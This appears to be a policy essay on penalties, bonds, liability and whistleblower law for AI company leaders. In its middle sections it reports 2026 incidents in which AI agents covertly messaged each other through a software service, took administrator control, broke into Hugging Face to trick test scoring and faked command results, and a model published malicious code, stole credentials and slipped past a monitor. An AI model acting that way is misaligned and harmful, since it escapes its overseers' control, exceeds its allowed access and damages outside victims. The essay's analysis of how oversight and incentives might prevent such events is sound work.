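The closest precedent for a personal bond on AI leaders comes from banking. In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued for using pay to improve bankers' behaviour. According to Fox Business' *Fines At Banks Should Be Paid From Deferred Compensation*, he wanted banks to defer more of their employees' pay, for up to ten years, and to use deferred pay to cover most of their fines. If fines used up that pool of deferred pay, banks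 could move more pay into it.

*Performance Bonds for Bankers* (2016), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, proposes putting part of each senior manager's pay into a cash bond, which the manager's bank would hold for five years and release over the next five. It estimates that if Wells Fargo had started in 2005 and split deferred pay equally between stock and cash, two executives would have built up about $140 million in bonds by 2015. Together with their unvested stock, that would have covered Wells Fargo's whole $185 million fine.

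The board eventually took back about as much without such a scheme, so the bonds would have added less money than the calculation suggests, but they would have made the money easier and quicker to collect. They would have done little to deter new employees, who would not have had time to build up much of a bond. An AI company could avoid that problem by requiring part of the bond when employees join.

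In *Clean Politician Bonds*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that a political candidate could post $1 million, payable to anyone who proves that the candidate lied, took bribes or cheated in some other way. A similar bond for AI leaders might pay whoever proved that a leader had approved a release without the promised tests. This would raise the chance of a leader getting caught, but a large reward could tempt people to invent evidence or demand money for their silence.

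Personal bonds for AI leaders extend these ideas from other fields. The best-developed financial proposals for AI catastrophes instead put the cost on companies, insurers or investors.

### Putting the cost on companies and investors

With a catastrophe bond, unlike a posted bond, outside investors stand to lose the money. They put it in a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to the company or insurer that issued the bond, which uses it to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Investors would presumably demand more interest from a developer they thought was dangerous, so the rate could be a useful measure of how risky they think it is. But the bond works like insurance for the developer, so it reduces what the developer's leaders stand to lose through their shares.

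A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose that frontier developers form one to enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research. They argue that lawsuits are slow and usually end in settlements instead of expert investigations. Developers would have a financial reason to stop each other from taking reckless risks, though they might hesitate to show their competitors how their models work.

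Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think ordinary insurance for AI agents could cover losses in the billions of dollars by 2030. For disasters such as biological attacks or a loss of control over AI, they think special arrangements are needed, possibly including a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support.

Under shared residual liability, other developers would pay when the one responsible could not. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes setting each company's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. He expects companies to respond by monitoring each other and sharing safety research. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, in which an accident at one plant can cost the owners of other reactors up to about $160 million per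 reactor.

The scheme would raise more money than any personal bond could, but perhaps less than it appears. A very large disaster could leave the other developers owing trillions of dollars just as investors were selling off AI shares, making the money harder to raise. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

He would normally make the responsible company use up its own money before others paid, but he also considers saving it from bankruptcy if, for example, it was close to a safety breakthrough. Its founders might then keep valuable shares while rival companies paid for the disaster it caused. A law could require the founders to give up those shares in return for the rescue.

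| Tool | Who puts up the money | When | What the responsible company's chief executive loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bond | The executive | Before the activity | The bond, unless someone reimburses it |
| Company bond | The developer | Before the activity | A small part of it, through shares |
| Catastrophe bond | Outside investors | Before the disaster | None of the investors' money |
| Mutual insurer | Member developers | Mostly before the disaster | Part of any increase in premiums, through shares |
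| Shared residual liability | Other developers | After the disaster | Nothing beyond their stake in their own company |

A mutual could also require the leaders of its member companies to post personal bonds. Its experts could judge a safety breach, and it would risk its own money if it ignored one. But an outside panel should decide whether a bond is forfeited, because the mutual's other members would be competitors who might want a rival founder to lose $1 billion.

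## Can a penalty work if it arrives too late or no one is left to collect it?

Each tool described so far needs someone to use it after a disaster: a board to cancel shares, a court to order damages, or a panel to decide who keeps a bond. If AI kills everyone, nobody can do any of this. The chance that the founder pays, q in the earlier formula, falls to zero, and no fine is large enough to make up for that. Trout says extinction risks are "obviously" impossible to insure commercially.

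People could also survive a catastrophe that closed the courts or made money worthless, and the threat of prison would then be as empty as the threat of a fine. A company or government can still act beforehand by delaying payouts until the outcome is known and by penalising dangerous conduct that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

### Stopping people from spending the money first

Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that money will be worthless in five years. The table holds the share price constant and leaves out tax and interest.

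| What the employee does | If money keeps its value (95%) | If money becomes worthless (5%) | Average amount the employee can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells now and spends everything within five years | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Sells now and saves everything | $10 million | $0 | $9.5 million |
| Has to wait five years to sell | $10 million | $0 | $9.5 million |

A forced wait costs the spender $500,000 on average and the saver nothing. It also gives the spender a reason to be careful. If a risky release would raise the 5% chance to 6%, an employee who has to wait would lose another $100,000 on average, while one who had already spent the money would lose none of it.

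Deferred pay is a small incentive compared with the wish to stay alive. Anyone who would give up $10 million to avoid dying already has a stronger reason to oppose a release they believe could kill them. Deferral adds more when the employee expects to survive a catastrophe that makes money worthless.

It also does little to the very rich. Anthropic's founders could hardly spend $20 billion on themselves in five years, so most of their wealth would still be unspent if money became worthless. They could give it away, though, and a long deferral would delay those donations, including any to AI safety research. A deferral rule could exempt gifts to charities that the donor does not control.

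### A bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that AI will soon end the world. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030.

An ordinary bet would be useless to Yudkowsky, because he could not collect his winnings after the end of the world. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist therefore has to pay the pessimist in advance. If the world ends, the pessimist has had extra money to spend. Caplan later made the same bet with Greg Colburn, paying him $250 in return for a promise of $500.

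The terms are reasonable for someone as worried as Yudkowsky. At an interest rate of 2% above inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. If he spends the money in time, he should expect to gain on average if he puts the chance of the world ending above about 35%.

Caplan is in much the same position as an employee with deferred pay, since he gave up money he could have spent and gets it back only if the world survives. An AI employee who sells shares today has a better deal than Yudkowsky, because they get the money early and owe nothing in 2030.

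The bet also relies on trust, because locking up $200 to guarantee repayment would have left Yudkowsky with less to spend before the end and made the bet pointless for him. Deferred pay and posted bonds avoid this problem because they are meant to stop people from spending the money.

### Four years may be too long

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

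On these forecasts, a British-style deferral would cover the right period. If a company deferred $10 million in December 2026 and paid out a quarter of it each year, $7.5 million would still be unpaid at the start of 2028. But Anthropic's staff could have sold most of their vested shares by then, and a deferral rule for new awards would not apply to the proceeds.

Punishment would come long after the forecast dates. British regulators took five years to fine Carlos Abarca after the computer failure at TSB, and the Fukushima executives' cases ran for more than 14 years. A similar case about a model released in mid-2027 might not end until 2032 or later. By then AI could have changed the economy so much that nobody can predict what a fine or a large fortune would be worth.

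Losing deferred pay is also less of a threat to people who believe in short timelines. An executive who thinks there is a 50% chance that money will not matter by 2030 values $10 million due that year at about $5 million, so the threat of losing it deters only half as much. But the AI Futures forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and an executive could accept them and still expect money to matter.

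The forecasts may well change again. Three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. A company that believes the new dates should prefer penalties it can apply within weeks and write them into contracts now instead of waiting for a law.

### Penalties for near misses

A penalty can arrive in time if something other than a catastrophe triggers it. The trigger could be a near miss, a breach of the company's safety framework (its published rules for testing and protecting dangerous models), an attempt to hide a problem, or a late report. Trout proposes making developers liable for events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses as well as those that did.

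A penalty for a near miss can be much smaller than one for a catastrophe, because near misses are more common. Suppose a careless choice makes a catastrophe 0.1 percentage points more likely and a near miss 5 points more likely. If leaders always pay, a $2 million penalty for the near miss has the same average cost to them as a $100 million penalty for the catastrophe. The smaller penalty is much easier to collect, since the company and the courts still exist after a near miss.

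Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages applies this idea to lawsuits. Under the plan in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a company that caused a smaller accident would also pay for having risked a related disaster so large that no one could collect damages for it. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

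Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a related catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, which nobody could pay. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. A court could collect for that harm only when the smaller accident happens, which is 10% of the time, so to collect $100 million on average it would have to add $1 billion to the $10 million of ordinary damages.

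The change matters even more if a person has to pay. A $10 trillion judgment is 500 times the fortune of one of Anthropic's founders, but a founder could pay $1 billion and remain very rich. The average Anthropic employee, with $43.9 million, could pay only about 4% of that $1 billion. A court that charged both the company and its leader the full $1 billion would charge for the same risk twice, so a law would have to divide the bill. The leader might also have to pay more of their share personally than they would with ordinary damages, because California does not let insurers cover punitive damages.

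The strict liability that Weil favours is harder to justify for an individual, who might lose a fortune over an accident they had done everything possible to prevent. Personal liability could apply only to leaders who had neglected a specific duty.

American courts could not easily adopt the proposal on their own. They award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that might have happened but did not. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and in this example they are 100 times as large. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout warns that the plan might be unconstitutional. He also thinks that accidents closely related to a catastrophe might be hard to find, and that companies would get only a vague signal about what to fix. He would rather have the government insure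 the worst risks and charge developers according to how dangerous they are. That would give companies a clearer price, but it would affect leaders only through their shares.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the plan would not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first, such as an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. He also recommends compulsory insurance, partly because leaders who don't expect smaller accidents will not worry about paying for them.

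### OpenAI had two months of warnings

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how these triggers might work. The first signs appeared in May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. AI agents in training were supposed to work separately, but some left notes for each other in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had also used it to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around then.

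On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team said the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents built a new message board using a different method. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

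Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring.

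Establishing which people were responsible is harder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not name whoever approved the restart on 7 July. It says the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though other staff had seen it in May and June. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, so the investigators did not assess the company's safeguards or response.

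### Anthropic found out months later

Anthropic's leaders had no comparable series of alerts. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models were instructed that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the exercises.

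In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library used by Python programmers. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. The model then used a password or key it had stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The first review missed some of the test runs. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

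Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' values, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both behaviours before, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe.

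### Which trigger would have applied?

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Yes, by 5 July at the latest | Yes, but only once the company looked |
| Breach of the safety framework | Possibly | Unclear |
| Concealment by leaders | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Late reporting | Depends on which warning starts the clock | Probably not, if the clock starts when the company finds the incident |

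The near-miss trigger would have been the most useful at OpenAI. OpenAI discovered the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, and an event like that is easy to define and prove. Before letting the tests resume, an executive with $2 million at stake would have had good reason to ask what the agents had been doing. It is more debatable whether the takeover was a near miss for a catastrophe, since the agents were trying to get better test scores and did limited damage. A contract could avoid that argument by listing specific events as triggers, such as an agent gaining unauthorised administrator access.

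The penalty should fall on whoever had the power to make the tests safe. The clearest individual decision in OpenAI's account is the on-call team's advice on 27 June, but fining those employees would probably not address the larger failure. OpenAI already had software that checked its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It would be better to penalize the executive who decided which tests to monitor, or who never made sure that anyone decided.

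A trigger that depended on leaders knowing about the danger might have failed, because the warnings never reached the right people. The British test of whether leaders took reasonable steps would work better.

A penalty tied to breaches of OpenAI's framework is less certain to be triggered. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. The framework requires safeguards for models at that level even during development, so running one with reduced safeguards could be a breach. But OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached that level, and a personal penalty would give its leaders a reason to delay the decision.

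A penalty for known dangers would have punished no one in Anthropic's case, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environments were open to the internet. A duty to check them, like the one a British-style regime would impose, would have worked better. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet in advance and monitoring the tests as they ran could have exposed the problem sooner. Such a duty should apply to whoever controls the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's leaders were responsible for the model, but not for the decision to give it access.

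Weil's formula would be much harder to apply to either company. A court could estimate what the break-ins cost the victims, but it would also have to estimate the chance that the same flaws would lead to a catastrophe. Experiments might help a little. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A court could use such figures to compare how often different models take harmful actions, but not to work out whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

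### How leaders could avoid the triggers

The easiest way to avoid a penalty for near misses is not to look for them. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search, and the two victims it managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks. Suppose a leader would pay $2 million after reporting a near miss, and an outsider has a 5% chance of discovering one that the leader hides. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper, which is nearly the whole holding of an average Anthropic employee. It would be more practical to charge little or nothing for incidents that a company finds and reports quickly, unless someone had ignored earlier warnings.

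Leaders could also fix the visible problem and leave the danger in place. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the routes that it knew about, but agents found new ones within days. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to avoid blame, but a company under threat of penalties would be tempted to make this kind of repair. Weil recognises the problem, and would base punitive damages on how much the cheapest way to prevent more small accidents would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The greater the reduction, the higher the damages would be.

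A company could also reduce its near misses by running fewer dangerous tests. Developers switch off some safeguards in hacking tests because they need to know what a model can do. Penalising leaders for the results would discourage useful research, so the penalty should be for failing to contain the test.

The wording of a trigger can also affect how honest a company is about its mistakes. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have". If millions of dollars depended on the choice of word, lawyers would probably insist on "could". Anthropic might also have kept its first, milder explanation if calling the incidents misalignment had cost its leaders money. Triggers based on plain facts, such as whether a model entered someone else's system, would leave companies less room to soften their accounts.

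One of OpenAI's new rules would make a good trigger for a penalty. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An investigator could check from the records whether they did so, without judging how dangerous the model was. But the rule doesn't apply if the monitoring fails to raise an alert. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation.

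### Gaps in the duty to report

A penalty for late reporting needs a clear duty to report, and current law covers very little of what happened in the 2026 break-ins. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins.

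One category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It might apply to OpenAI. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the agents' records contained false command results that agents had deliberately created, although these were obvious trial runs and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal their actions, so its four incidents would probably not count, even though one involved access to a real company's database.

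The deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, which rewards the company for not searching. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened and could still have met a 15-day deadline. A stronger law would require companies to search their test records regularly and report any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whether or not it caused serious harm.

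The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. To support personal penalties, investigators would also need to examine what managers knew and decided, which METR could not do at OpenAI. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, letting it see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

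## How would personal exposure affect staff who assess and report risk?

Penalties for near misses and skipped tests work only if someone inside the company notices the problem and reports it. That person usually owns company shares, has a boss who could fire them, and works with people whose wealth depends on the next release. A badly designed penalty would give them another reason not to report the problem.

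### Cash for the people who judge risk

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who works on AI safety, described a conflict of interest at AI companies. The staff who judge whether a model is safe to build or release receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Anyone who reports a serious risk could therefore lose a lot of money. Scholl proposed paying these staff in cash instead.

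Suppose an assessor owns $10 million of shares and finds a fault that would delay a release. If the delay cuts the share price by 10%, reporting the fault costs the assessor $1 million. Staying silent might add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless, which costs the assessor $10,000 on average. The assessor would be financially better off reporting the fault only if staying silent added more than 10 percentage points to that chance.

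Ryan Greenblatt favoured paying risk assessors in cash, despite the strongest objection he had heard, which was that a warning is more convincing when the person who gives it stands to lose money as a result. Colleagues may also trust assessors more if they are ordinary employees with the same shares as everyone else. Another participant in the discussion replied that a company should act on the size of the risk, regardless of what the person giving the warning stood to lose. Greenblatt agreed that this would be ideal but did not expect companies to manage risk that well.

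He is probably right. When assessors stand to lose a lot personally by raising an alarm, each alarm is more credible, but they raise fewer of them, and nobody can count the ones they decided not to raise.

Anthropic could afford to pay its risk assessors in cash instead of equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 100 assessors would cost roughly $28 million a year. Recruiting them could be harder, because many good researchers would hesitate to take a job without the chance of large equity gains. Anthropic's valuation rose nearly 16-fold between March 2025 and June 2026, so $280,000 of equity from the start of that period would have grown to about $4.4 million, ignoring dilution.

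Assessors at a listed company could also spend their cash salaries on its shares, and many already own some. The company would have to forbid them to buy shares and make them sell any they own. American accounting rules already bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Federal officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. Congress could offer AI assessors the same terms.

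Cash pay would not make an assessor careful, but fining assessors only for missed dangers would lead them to flag everything, and executives would soon learn to ignore them. Someone in the same discussion suggested paying assessors nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. As another participant replied, this would exclude capable people with no other income, and would leave those who took the job short of money and open to pressure.

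### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

Another suggestion in that discussion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that was safely making life much better. Ordinary shares can make staff rich from a dangerous model that happens not to cause a disaster, but windfall equity would pay them nothing for it.

The effect of a payout depends heavily on whether it is tied to the company's success or to how AI turns out for the whole world. Staff paid for the company's success would still want their employer to beat its rivals, and they could lose the whole payout if a pause let a rival overtake. A payout tied to the world's outcome would also reward them if a rival succeeded, so a pause would only delay the money. But few employees can do much to change that outcome, so the payout would give them little reason to work harder or more carefully.

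Someone would also have to decide when AI had become safe. A hidden flaw might appear years after the payout, and staff with billions of dollars at stake would press for an early decision. An independent panel could make the decision and hold back part of the money for some years afterward. Staff would need good salaries in the meantime, so windfall equity is better suited to replacing some of their shares than all of their pay.

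### Staff who would lose from a pause

Even if assessors have no shares, their colleagues might resist a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who train the largest models would lose the most from a pause and have the most power to oppose it. They have high status, long-standing connections throughout the company and skills that rivals want. If they would leave during a pause, the company has a strong reason never to start one. Those who left would speed up a competitor's work.

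OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, and his removal had put the sale in doubt. Loyalty and anger at the board surely mattered too, so it is unclear how many employees were protecting their money.

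The sums are much larger now. If a pause cut Anthropic's share price to half its listing level, the average employee would lose about $22 million.

The essay recommends that companies agree to pause together, warn staff early, plan other work for them, and offer unhappy employees paid time off, perhaps for several years. One reader added that companies should pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if work on more capable models stopped, and another suggested buying back their shares. Anthropic could not afford to buy back every employee's shares, because at the listing price its employees' equity was worth nearly three times what the company raised.

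Selling shares to outside investors makes staff less afraid of a pause, but it also leaves them with less to lose in a catastrophe. Holding part of the proceeds in escrow as government bonds would solve both problems, because the bonds would keep their value during a pause and staff could still forfeit them for a serious breach of safety rules.

Many employees say they would accept slower progress. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. This is encouraging, but signing a statement about governments is much easier than stopping work at one's own company. Staff would also find it easier to accept a pause that bound every developer, because no rival could take their company's lead.

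### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before May 2024, OpenAI used its power over staff equity to keep former employees quiet. People who left received an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, according to the Vox report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The documents allowed 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI gave people only seven.

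Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing. He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

Vox published its report on 17 May. The next day Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" (*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Leaked documents then showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, which suggested that he did know (Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*), though he may not have read them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff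 that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had risked.

OpenAI's threat could silence people even if the company never carried it out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. A company with a clawback clause could threaten critics less openly, by having its lawyers tell a departing critic that the board was still reviewing whether an old mistake justified taking back their pay.

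Longer deferral makes this worse. Under a British-style rule, a researcher who resigned over a dangerous release would have money at risk for another four years, which would give them a reason to stay silent when a warning would be most useful. To avoid this, the contract should list every ground for recovery and state that criticism is never one of them. If someone has recently reported a safety problem, an outside panel should decide whether they lose any pay.

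The power to stop people from selling their shares is nearly as strong as the power to cancel them. OpenAI's documents also let it keep former employees out of tender offers, which could have left them with shares they couldn't sell. Anthropic's staff can sell on the stock market once their lock-ups end, but OpenAI's staff still need the company's cooperation to sell.

### Does blame suppress bad news?

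Aviation regulators decided long ago that learning about mistakes mattered more than punishing every one. In December 1974 an airliner crew misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

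The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA began running the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found another violation by them in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

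Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year until a 2001 law made reports confidential and protected people who reported within 72 hours. They filed 980 the following year. The law also punished controllers for failing to report, so the protection alone does not explain the increase. But the number of incidents could hardly have risen 65-fold in a year, so nearly all of them must have gone unreported before the law.

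Blame can also make dangerous workplaces look safe. In 1996 Amy Edmondson of Harvard published a study of medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. The better-led teams recorded more errors, though she had expected them to make fewer, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, so the better-led teams were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. With only eight units, the study can't rule out real differences in care.

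Industrial studies point the same way:

- Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) questioned 98 packaging workers at three plants. Under 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. Workers said they feared reprisals, and managers wanted to reach a target of zero reported injuries.
- Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared workers' accounts with official injury records at 38 construction contractors. Companies where workers thought management took safety seriously left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, while the others left out 81%.

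These studies mostly concern people who report their own mistakes or injuries, while an AI evaluator often reports a problem someone else caused. The effect on evaluators could be weaker, because they are not confessing to anything, or stronger, because the report could cost a powerful executive a lot of money.

Either way, the person who would pay the penalty should not control the reports. Engineers could send the reports to an outside body that removes names, as NASA does. The Danish results also support charging people little or nothing for incidents they report promptly.

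Companies and governments can also pay people to report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Most of the named whistleblowers said they had been fired, forced out or given different duties. A share of the fine would be a small reward under California's frontier AI law, because the maximum fine is $1 million. Even a 30% share would be $300,000, less than 1% of the average Anthropic employee's equity.

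### What American law protects

California's frontier AI law has banned some retaliation since January 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It protects warnings about dangers to the public only if the risk reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who found the same problem might have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal acts.

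There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

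Under the bill, employees who won a retaliation case could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, but courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested shares. Suppose a company fires an engineer who earns $280,000 a year in cash and has $10 million of unvested shares. If the engineer wins after a year without work and the court ignores the shares, the double pay comes to $560,000, about 5% of what the engineer lost. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

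They also point out that many AI employees have visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal could force them to leave the country. The bill would not cover staff at independent evaluators that work with AI companies without a paid contract. Another clause protects warnings about a danger only if the company failed to respond appropriately, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

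### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

Their accounts of why they were fired differ from the company's. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it accused her of opening an executive's email, which she could still access because IT had not acted on her request to be removed.

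OpenAI said all three employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). An internal memo said the company agreed with the employees' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

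Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company with dangerous models has good reason to protect confidential information, and working on safety does not excuse breaking confidentiality rules. But the three say that colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if every dismissal was justified, staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid talking to evaluators altogether.

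The federal bill might not have helped, because it protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to METR. Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The dismissals came about five weeks after METR published its findings, so this rule could have required OpenAI to justify them, but only if the law also protected employees who spoke to an approved evaluator.

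### Who should be exposed?

Hundreds of people contribute to a model and any of them might notice a fault, so companies could put everyone's pay at risk. But a group penalty would turn colleagues against the person who reports the fault. If 500 engineers each lose $100,000 when the company records a serious incident, one person's report would cost the team $50 million.

It would also be unfair to junior staff. An engineer two years out of university may have no power to delay a release, and losing 40% of a $1 million holding could cost them a home. A founder could lose 99% of $20 billion and still have $200 million. The size of the penalty should therefore depend on a person's authority as well as their wealth. One possible division is:

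| Group | What they could lose | Grounds for losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who still influence decisions | Sale proceeds held in escrow, or a posted bond | Overriding a required safeguard, or punishing someone who reported a danger |
| Executives who approve tests and releases | Deferred pay | Skipping required checks, ignoring a warning, or punishing the person who gave it |
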